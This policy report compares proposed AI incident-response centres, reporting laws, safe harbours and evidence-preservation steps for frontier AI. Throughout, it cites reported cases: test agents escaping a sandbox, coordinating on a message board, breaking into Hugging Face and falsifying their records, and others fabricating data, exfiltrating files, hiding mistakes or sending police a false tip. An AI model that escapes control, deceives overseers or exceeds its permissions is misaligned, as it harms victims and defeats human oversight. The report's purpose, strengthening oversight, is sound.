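The plan closest to CERT/CC is the "AI Lead Rapid Response Team" proposed by Krishnan and Hebert (2023), both deans at Carnegie Mellon, CERT/CC's home university. *Back to the future* names CERT/CC as the model for the team. Three months later, NAIAC, a committee that advises the US president, formally recommended the idea in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023).

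NAIAC complained that AI safety depended on piecemeal efforts, such as incident databases and voluntary commitments, with no institution to connect the companies that make AI systems with those that use them. It wanted an existing federally funded research centre, the same type of institution as the SEI, to host the team. The Commerce Department would lead, and other agencies would share the sponsorship. Companies could then share proprietary information in a setting they trusted. NAIAC also pointed out that the original CERT had basic capabilities within several months because it started inside an existing institute.

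The plan is based on an emergency service but includes little about handling emergencies. The team would keep a list of alerts and coordinate responses, but the committee did not describe who would take a call or what would happen next. The team would also help train federal employees, study how AI affects financial markets and look out for deepfake videos. Krishnan and Hebert also wanted it to offer AI products a voluntary seal of approval. That could create a conflict of interest, because the team would have a reason to play down incidents involving products it had approved.

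### Designs that start with a report

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives a much fuller account of the first day. Ortega, of the model-testing group Apollo Research, worried that a government would hear about a threat too late because a developer's staff could not tell whether an event counted as an incident.

The regime has three phases. In the first, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident. In the second phase, the developer reports the incident to a government agency within 24 hours, for example on an emergency phone line, and the agency coordinates containment. In the third, the agency investigates and can order all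 relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

In Ortega's worked example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed that the model's safeguards would withstand jailbreaking. Six hours later, the developer phones the agency, which warns the grid's operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened and passes the attacker's internet addresses to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts its investigation, obtains the complete logs and finds a new jailbreak. It then requires developers to test future models against similar attacks.

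Ortega's definition would have been useful at OpenAI in June, when staff had to decide whether a message board shared by agents mattered. If OpenAI had claimed in writing that its agents could not leave the sandbox or talk to each other, the answer would have been obvious. But the regime covers only publicly released models, and much of the damage in July came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Ortega accepts that developers could write such documents for internal models too. Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, so Ortega suggests that the agency review the documents before release. Ortega leaves open whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate.

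Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, proposed that the UK's technology department monitor AI incidents, coordinate the response to major ones and investigate their causes. The aim was to keep ministers from learning about incidents through the news. As first steps, government bodies would report failures in their own use of AI, regulators would help identify gaps, and the department would build a team, possibly with a pilot database. Government bodies could start reporting without help from developers, but their reports would not reveal an escaped AI agent. The proposal's summary does not describe how the department would respond on the first day of an emergency.

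By September 2025, the think tank was asking for much more. In Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it called safeguards based on voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". It wanted the law to require developers to report serious incidents and to give the government emergency powers to obtain information, direct companies and restrict access to models. With those powers, ministers could act on the first day even if a developer refused to help.

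More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, are relying on companies to cooperate without such a threat. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that their alliance was drafting a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, preserve prompts and other records, and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Governments could only observe. The draft contains no formal safe harbour, but an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". However, supporting a draft requires very little of a company, so it doesn't show whether members would report incidents that embarrass them.

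The deadline also allows slow reporting. OpenAI's staff found the break-in on their own server on Sunday 5 July. If that had counted as a reportable near-miss, SAFE might not have received the report until Thursday 9 July, by which time the agents were back on the internet. A 24-hour deadline would have required a report by 6 July, the day before OpenAI restarted the tests.

### Designs that start with the government's knowledge

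In mid-2025 the US safety institute had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged institute called CAISI+, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing facility, cut off from outside networks. CAISI+ would need that facility to hold developers' model weights for testing without an unacceptable risk of theft.

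In an emergency, CAISI+ would assess the danger and warn the president and the National Security Council. Its director could call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. This would get senior officials' attention in a catastrophe, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, which needed someone to identify an intruder. CAISI+ would take 18 months or more to reach full emergency capacity. It would start with voluntary agreements that give it access to models in a crisis, while the White House studied whether CAISI+ needed powers to compel access.

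Hersman (2026) wrote *Before the Next Mythos Moment* in response to the US government forcing Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos and Fable, on 12 June 2026 over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went along, without an agreed set of facts.

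Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center would give AI companies and intelligence agencies a permanent, classified channel. Companies would report suspicious users, high-risk prompts and dangerous abilities, and the agencies would tell them what real attackers were trying to do. The centre would begin with biological risks. In a crisis it would pass on warnings, but Hersman does not describe it containing an incident.

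Companies would take part voluntarily. In return, Hersman proposes limits on using what they share to punish them, safe harbour and a role in running the centre. Hersman also wants relief from export-control rules, under which a company can risk prosecution for passing on a finding related to weapons. Security clearances are a harder problem because few company employees would have them, and Hersman expects those who do to be US citizens. A victim like Hugging Face would probably receive only a version of the information with the secrets removed, if it received anything.

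### Warning people who can defend themselves

CERT/CC's method needs some adjustment when there is nothing to patch. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a clearinghouse that would take reports of dangerous abilities in models and pass each one to people who could defend against that ability. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee), the stated aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the information becomes public. If a model could design a new toxin, for example, the clearinghouse might warn laboratories that could develop a test for it.

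Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies this idea to models that developers use internally, which Ortega's regime leaves out. Separate groups would handle cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and model theft or sabotage. Each would have a plan ready for the first day, such as isolating a network or cutting off access to a model. The experts handling a report would be independent of the developer that sent it. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, because neither suggested host agency has a mandate to require reports.

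To help with triage, Mehta multiplies three quantities: the effective computing power used to train a model, its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. A powerful model sealed in a sandbox therefore scores close to zero. To address this danger, Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculates the score whenever their reach changes. That would work only if the developer knew what its agents could reach, and OpenAI did not know this in July.

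### Crisis plans without a new centre

Some proposals would prepare existing institutions instead. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue for adding AI incidents to Australia's crisis management framework. They worry that officials might otherwise first meet the developers and data-centre operators they need during a crisis.

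On the first day, the government's existing coordination body would bring these people together to choose from prepared options, such as restricting a model, rolling back a service or isolating affected systems. Because most of the companies involved would be abroad, Grundy and Sadler want Australia to build relationships with them before an incident. They also want the government to check that its critical infrastructure rules cover large AI computing providers.

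In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) base their scheme on the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They argue that Chinese rules already require assessments and incident reports but do too little to make developers prepare for catastrophe. When an emergency began, the developer would suspend or restrict the model and tell the authorities. Computing providers could cut off the hardware that a runaway model needed to copy itself. Afterwards, investigators would look for mistakes without assigning blame.

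Most of the scheme is about prevention, and it does not specify which office would lead the response. Zhang and colleagues want China to require developers to publish their safety plans in advance. They have good reason not to rely on promises, since eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish such plans had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

### How the designs compare

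The table compares the designs on six qualities suggested by CERT/CC's record. "No provision" means the proposal is silent on the point.

| Design | One contact point | Technical competence | Neutral host | Protection from secondary use | Stable funding | Answer when no patch exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response team | One team, no hotline described | AI and its applications | Federally funded research centre | Trusted setting, no written rule | Several agencies | General response plans |
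| Three-phase regime | Emergency phone line | Left open | Government agency, unnamed | No provision | No provision | Containment across agencies |
| CAISI+ | For the president, not victims | 80–150 technical staff | Commerce Department | No provision | Five-year authorisation proposed | Warnings to the president |
| Threat fusion centre | For participating companies | Cleared experts from both sides | Undecided; shared governance | Firewalls and safe harbour | Shared costs, no figure | Warnings and better safeguards |
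| UK incident system | Technology department | To be built | Government department | None in its summary | None in its summary | Emergency restrictions (2025 version) |
| Australian crisis plan | Existing coordination body | Outside experts | Government | No provision | No provision | Restrict, roll back or isolate |
| Four-phase scheme | Channels to authorities | Developers and vetted experts | No provision | Blameless reviews only | No provision | Suspend models or hardware |
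| SAFE | For members | Members' security experts | Industry alliance | Confidential first report, no safe harbour | None reported | Shared security controls |

The proposals pay surprisingly little attention to secondary use of reported information, given CERT/CC's experience. Only Hersman proposes a clear barrier to it, even though the Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses value when companies fear penalties or lawsuits. Legal compulsion can partly replace trust, as in Ortega's regime, but the agency would still need developers to notice incidents and describe them honestly.

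Most of the designs are also vague about funding. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests this is because a few organisations would pay for shared response capacity while the benefits were spread widely, which gives everyone a reason to invest too little. Among these designs, only CAISI+ has a detailed budget, and much of that money is for testing and research.

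### Extending cyber response or founding a new body

The main disagreement is whether to add AI incidents to the work of existing cyber teams or create a separate organisation. The best argument for using cyber teams is that the most serious incidents of 2026 were break-ins. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the models in the Hugging Face case exploited many previously unknown software flaws. The victim of such an attack needs to shut out the intruder and replace stolen credentials, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. National cyber teams know how to help with this, have foreign contacts, and handle enough ordinary incidents to stay in practice. A new centre would have to build all of this while competing for the same experts.

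Cyber teams have also started to deal with incidents that AI agents cause without an attacker. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a 2026 conference that companies' own agents now commonly cause unintended events that security staff have to manage, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's CNCERT warned that OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies in early 2026, might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data.

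Grundy and Sadler object that cyber triage can call the wrong people. Australia's cyber plan covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. The cybersecurity minister would still lead the response under the plan, and network specialists might examine computers that were working normally before anyone called biologists and health officials. CNCERT's warning does not really answer this objection, because the deleted emails it mentions are a loss of data and so fit the cyber definition. The false murder tip that Anthropic's agent sent to the Philadelphia police falls outside that definition.

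Hersman adds that government and industry have established channels for sharing information about cyber threats, but not about biological threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues more broadly that existing incident response methods are not tailored to frontier AI and that current practice is fragmented and sometimes improvised.

Habits from cybersecurity can mislead responders even when there has been a break-in. In July, OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests. That would have been a reasonable way to end many cyber incidents, but the same models were still there and found another way out. A body that specialised in AI would be more likely to ask what the models might do next.

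Supporters of cyber teams can fairly reply that an existing team could meet this need by adding different experts. A cyber desk could ask every caller whether AI might be involved, and keep a list of biologists and model specialists to call at night. That would answer much of Grundy and Sadler's objection, and they also want to adapt an existing crisis framework. The team would find it harder to keep its specialists free for AI emergencies during a wave of ransomware attacks, especially if there had been no AI emergency for months.

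A separate body could keep its specialists available, but it would have to persuade victims to call an organisation they might never have heard of. Hugging Face went to the police in July, so the new body would probably depend on the police and cyber teams to pass on many of its first calls.

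## Reporting thresholds, deadlines and legal protection

The police and national cyber teams can pass on calls from victims, but a warning before anyone is harmed has to come from the developer. Several people inside the company can stop that warning before it reaches the centre.

### From the engineer to the centre

Suppose an engineer notices test agents using a message board that nobody built for them, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. A report then depends on six decisions:

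1. The engineer decides whether to raise an alert or dismiss what they saw as noise.
2. The on-call responder decides whether to stop the agents and save their records.
3. The incident lead decides what kind of event it is, such as a software flaw, a near-miss or a control incident.
4. The company's lawyers decide whether any law requires a report, and when the deadline started to run.
5. A senior executive decides whether to report anyway if no law requires it, and how much to include.
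6. The duty analyst at the centre decides whether to accept the report and how urgent it is.

OpenAI's alert of 27 June went no further than the on-call staff, who advised that the test could continue. News of the break-in that staff found on 5 July went beyond them, but OpenAI handled it as a software flaw and reported it to the supplier, JFrog.

An engineer who disagreed with such a decision could report it to someone other than their managers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they take grave concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The list does not include a university centre like CERT/CC. Legislators who want engineers to call such a centre should add it by name.

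The centre should accept a report once it knows whether the agent is still active, whom it may have reached and how to call back. It can classify the incident later, since both OpenAI and Hugging Face initially misjudged what they were dealing with in July. When the centre accepts a report, a named analyst should take charge of it, record the time and tell the caller when to expect the next contact.

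### What the laws require

SB 53 is already in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its other duties begin in 2028. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words.

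Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act creates a duty to report "serious incidents". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, and developers may rely on it to show that they comply.

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
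| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours after reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

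In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The code's deadlines depend on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

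The event that starts the clock matters as much as the number of days. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a cautious lawyer could argue that the company has discovered nothing until it finishes its investigation. OpenAI followed roughly that policy in the Medicare case. In New York and Illinois, the clock can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The New York and Illinois rule is better for emergencies, and all three states let companies amend their reports later.

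The state fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty sections don't cover them. In Europe, a developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

The state reports would also be of little use to responders. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to list the servers an agent used or the passwords it took. The EU code's first report must describe the victim, the model, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

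A centre could spare developers some of this duplication. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, or even a federal guidance document, in place of their own reporting rules. The centre could then take one report, send each regulator the few facts it needs, and keep the technical details with the people handling the incident.

### The Hugging Face incident under California law

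California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below their reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI. Three of the four clauses in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident clearly do not fit what happened.

One clause covers accessing, altering or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents took credentials and code, and nobody was hurt, so the clause does not cover the incident. Even the theft of OpenAI's most dangerous model would not count under this clause unless somebody was injured or killed as a result.

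Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk". The incident resembled two of the behaviours in that definition: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. No known estimate of the harm to Hugging Face is close to that scale.

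The clause on loss of control sounds like a description of July, but it too requires death or bodily injury.

The remaining clause is harder to rule out because it requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. The small falsifications that METR found in the agents' records might count as this kind of deception. The exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI.

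The officials could still reasonably answer that small falsifications do not demonstrate a greater risk of mass death. Someone else could reply that the risk was demonstrated when about 700 agents joined an attack on another company and some of them looked for ways to hide their activity. The law gives no test for choosing between these readings, and New York and Illinois will have the same argument because they have copied the clause. METR's findings also came out on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in.

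### Why its status in Europe is disputed

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack, since it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, breach fundamental rights or seriously harm property.

The fundamental rights clause is probably the most open to argument. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the clause might apply if the stolen material identified people. ITPro reported that user credentials were exposed, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) mentions service credentials, which need not identify anyone.

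The case for a duty to report rests mainly on guidance. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding. The code's five-day deadline for serious breaches, which covers cyberattacks, also supports a duty to report. The code's obligations apply throughout a model's life, including development, so a test of an unreleased model is not automatically exempt. Detailed draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not help interpret the duty in Article 55, because it deals with high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes that duty.

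The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The agents had left Hugging Face's systems three weeks before that. The AI Office's investigation may therefore depend as much on what OpenAI told it afterwards as on the break-in.

### Whether the deadlines would have helped

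If all these laws had applied in July and had treated the 5 July break-in as reportable, California's deadline would have been 20 July, the day OpenAI discovered its connection to Hugging Face anyway. The EU code's deadline would have been 10 July, a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. New York's and Illinois's would have been 8 July, the day after OpenAI restarted the tests. Only a 24-hour deadline like Ortega's would have fallen before the restart.

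If the deadline is short, the first report will contain mistakes, and the people writing it may be the ones needed to stop the agents. For an incident still in progress, the centre should therefore ask for a telephone call within hours and a written account later.

### Missed incidents and trivial reports

A reporting threshold based on harm keeps the number of reports low but delays them, because staff who find a runaway agent can usually tell that it left its sandbox or gained administrator access long before they can tell whether it harmed anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes events that could have caused harm but did not. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

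Near-misses are worth reporting because they show which controls are failing while they are still easy to fix. OpenAI had two such warnings before July. The EU code calls for near-miss data only if the near-misses may be connected to a serious incident, which is too late to help prevent that incident.

The drawback of collecting near-misses is the number of reports analysts would have to review. Suppose developers send a centre 1,000 near-misses a year, of which ten point to something dangerous, and analysts wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. That would produce about 50 false alarms a year, or roughly one a week, which is tolerable. With 10,000 reports and the same ten dangerous cases, there would be about 500 false alarms, and tired analysts might start dismissing the dangerous cases too.

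Companies could also report trivial events to look diligent. The developer with the best monitoring would probably report the most near-misses, so a public ranking by number of reports would penalise it for monitoring well. The centre should publish patterns instead of company totals.

It would help to set the reporting threshold by facts an engineer can check. A developer should call the centre at once if an agent has reached someone else's system or obtained credentials or control that nobody gave it, or if staff cannot confirm that it has stopped. Contained events, such as a blocked attempt to reach the internet, could go into a short monthly report.

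Some developers already publish reports of events that the state laws probably do not cover. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six incidents from the previous six months (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes. The disclosure was useful and went beyond what any of the laws clearly required. But a company that sets its own deadlines can also change them and decide which events they apply to. The public learned about the Medicare break-in eight days later, from the Australian government.

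### GovAI's recommendations and the objections to them

GovAI wants governments to extend compulsory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers could object to the number of reports and to revealing unreleased models. Collecting these reports in a separate monthly return would ease the first concern, and keeping them confidential would ease the second. California's law already covers internal use, so its main weakness is that it requires reports only when there is injury or catastrophic harm.

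GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses, which the EU does not require. Too few people are qualified to investigate every near-miss, so it would make sense to start with cases in which agents reached outsiders or the same failure happened twice. METR needed an invitation to investigate. Investigators would not need one if the law required investigations, but staff might then speak less freely.

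More reliable ways to tell whose agent did something would have spared Hugging Face a week of uncertainty. However, an agent trying to escape notice might remove its identifying label, and anyone running an open-weight model could do the same. These methods would work best for incidents like the Gemini one, in which the model was apparently not trying to hide.

The brief calls for rules on what data developers must preserve. In August, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it still had the agent's records from June. Keeping everything would be expensive and would expose customers' private conversations to later searches. A narrower rule could cover records of tests and internal runs, and require companies to freeze relevant records after an alert.

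Developers would also have to plan repairs, show that they had made them and share the lessons across the industry. Even OpenAI's experts were convinced on 7 July that they had solved the problem, so an official without technical help might approve a bad plan. Sharing details of how agents escaped could help attackers, so other developers should get them before the public does.

Another recommendation is to trial safe harbour for candid early reports. One objection is that negligent companies would escape the consequences, but whether they would depends on what the protection excludes.

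### Telling the people affected

The reporting sections of the state laws do not require a developer to tell the victim. The reports required by Article 55 also go to authorities. A company whose agent took an organisation's passwords could comply with all four laws without telling that organisation.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement does not fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how members use the agreement, and Services Australia was not a member.

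The law should require notice to anyone whose system an agent has entered as soon as the developer can identify them, without waiting for the investigation to finish. The first call need only give the system involved, the approximate time, any credentials the agent may have taken and the name of someone to ring back. The centre can help place the call and keep trying until someone answers. An email to a public inbox should not count as notice until a person has acknowledged it.

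Police may occasionally ask for a delay, for example if a suspect works for the victim. They should make that request in writing, with an expiry date, because the victim may be losing data in the meantime.

### Legal protection for those who report

The three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from authorities who could use them against the company. In California, the attorney general may share reports with other parts of government and is the only official who can sue for the fines. In Illinois, developers must send their reports directly to the official who can sue them.

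The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can still use what a company reports. OpenAI's notice led to an investigation, and the Office found the notice insufficient. Other companies may conclude that they should report more fully, or that they should avoid reporting whenever they can argue that an event falls outside the definition of a serious incident.

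US federal protection is patchy and keeps expiring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government, and shields them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived and extended it for short periods. EconoTimes reports that the latest extension, approved on 2 September 2026, ends on 11 December. A company deciding whether to set up a reporting channel cannot know whether the Act will still protect it after that date.

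Its scope is also a poor fit for AI. It would probably protect Hugging Face for sharing the name of the server its attackers used. It is much less likely to protect a developer's account of how its agents learned to cooperate, or of a false tip to the police, because neither is an obvious threat indicator.

Companies have also lost legal protection for group discussions. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, has created a council, ANCHOR-CI, where government and industry can discuss threats to critical infrastructure. It replaces CIPAC, which the department dismantled 15 months earlier. CIPAC gave participants liability protection, so executives could discuss incidents together without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The new council's charter omits that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield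 Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on the protection to speak candidly. A centre that held a call with several developers after an escape would face the same problem.

On 12 November 2026, the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this to an unnamed official, who said older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report.

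Developers would be unwise to rely on advice that changed so much in a month. The advice does not bind courts, state attorneys general or victims who sue, and a lawsuit may come years after the 12 months end. It is also unclear whom the advice would protect. Eastland describes an incentive for AI companies, whereas EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, describes encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks, and does not describe any legal protection as adopted.

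### What a safe harbour should not cover

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, supported liability protection because developers are reluctant to disclose facts that could increase their legal exposure. It also suggested that developers could pay a deposit in advance and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith, which would give them a financial reason to report.

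Developers may already face little liability when their agents act alone. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show if nobody told the agent to break in. Legal protection is therefore a weaker incentive to report than it sounds, and legislators should not make large concessions to provide it.

The most useful legal protection would stop regulators and litigants from using a report as evidence against a company that made it in good faith. It would be narrow, so they could still prove the same facts from logs, witnesses or the victim's records. If the protection also covered those facts, a company could shield its worst conduct from any court by reporting it first. The protection should also cover honest mistakes in an early report, as long as the company corrects them promptly.

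The safe harbour should not cover lying, destroying records or failing to warn the people affected. It should not take away a victim's right to compensation, or protect a company that deliberately used an agent to break the law. A developer that reports a failure and then restarts the same agents without a serious attempt to fix it should be liable for any harm that follows.

In the Medicare case, these rules would have protected a rough first report from OpenAI on 12 August, even if some details were wrong, but not the company's decision to wait until 10 September to tell Services Australia.

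## Technical access to models and evidence

An early telephone call lets the centre start work, but the caller may have misunderstood the incident or seen only part of it. Before advising anyone, the duty analyst has to find out what the system did, whether it could do so again, whether copies are running elsewhere and who else is exposed. The developer holds most of the evidence, and some of it would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

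### What each question requires

The victim of a break-in usually has logs, which automatically record which accounts signed in, what addresses they contacted and what files they opened. From its logs, Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) points out that this does not mean the agents were unable to make such a change or that they saw nothing else. To learn what the agents were trying to do, an analyst needs their transcripts, which only OpenAI had in July. These contain each agent's instructions, the reasoning it wrote down, its commands and the results.

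An analyst needs the exact version of the model involved in an incident to find out whether it could do the same thing again. Developers update their models often, so the current version may be a different one. The analyst also needs to run the model many times. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 100 reruns have only about a 10% chance of reproducing the behaviour, and the analyst needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The results also depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a group, and one of them tested alone might have looked harmless.

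Transcripts are less useful for finding copies of a model, which requires records of who read the weight files, how much data left the developer's network and which machines are running models. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. Agents can also pass on their methods without copying themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when newcomers read the message board.

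To work out who else is exposed, the centre needs lists of the addresses the agents contacted, the credentials they read, and the customers using the same model. Japan AISI warns that an organisation that doesn't understand the scope of an AI incident may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. For example, if the centre can't tell which version of a model misbehaved, a hospital might have to switch off software that was never at risk.

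### Levels of access

These needs can be arranged as levels of access. The times in the table are rough estimates for a developer that cooperates.

| Access | What it reveals | Time to arrange | Harm if someone breaches the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server names, addresses and times | Whether two reports describe the same event, and who should check their systems | Minutes to hours | Limited: exposes victims and may alert an attacker |
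| Logs and full transcripts | What the agents did and the reasons they wrote down | Hours with an agreement in place, a week or more without one | Serious: exposes unfixed flaws, working attacks and passwords |
| Use of the exact model on the developer's machines | How readily it repeats the behaviour | Hours to days | Serious: an intruder can use the model until the developer closes the account |
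| A rerun of the episode, staff interviews and training data | Why it happened | Days to weeks | Serious: exposes trade secrets as well as attack methods |
| A copy of the weights | Whatever testing can find, without the developer's help | Months, mostly to build a secure facility | Irreversible: the thief can run the model indefinitely |

The centre should use the lowest level of access that answers its question. Server names alone might have connected Hugging Face to OpenAI in July, and a telephone call is enough to pass them on.

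Finding the cause of an incident requires much more access. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. These experiments would probably take too long with a frontier model to help in an emergency.

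Developers have already granted some of this access when there was no emergency. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

The centre should not normally ask for a model's weights. It can test the model almost as well on the developer's machines, and if it stored weights from several developers, a thief could steal them all at once. It might make an exception when a developer cannot run the tests because an attacker controls its systems. Even then, the centre would need a secure facility, and the proposed CAISI+ would take many months to set one up. If a developer refuses to help, the centre would need someone with the legal power to compel the developer to cooperate.

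### Preserving the evidence

NIST, NSA and CISA list collecting evidence ahead of shutting agents down. The details are still developing, and NIST named evidence collection as an area for future work in November 2026. For an incident involving agents, a developer could work through these steps:

1. Suspend automatic deletion. The agencies recommend single-use machines for agents where possible. These limit what an agent can leave behind, but the evidence can disappear with the machine.
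2. Cut the agents' network access and pause their machines without switching them off, so that the contents of memory survive.
3. Copy the logs, starting with those the agents could not reach. The agencies recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and its records are a good place to start.
4. Copy the complete transcripts, including the raw reasoning.
5. Freeze the model by keeping its exact weights, together with the settings, safeguards and software that connected it to its tools.
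6. Calculate a hash of every file and send the hashes to the centre. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
7. Analyse copies, leave the originals alone and record everyone who handles them.

The hashes let the centre check later that nobody has changed the evidence, without storing the evidence itself. A thief would learn almost nothing from them. However, a hash can't reveal tampering that happened before it was calculated, so the developer should send the hashes within hours.

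Freezing the model also creates a risk that somebody will steal the stored copy. The developer should encrypt the copy, keep it off the network and agree with the centre on a date for deleting it.

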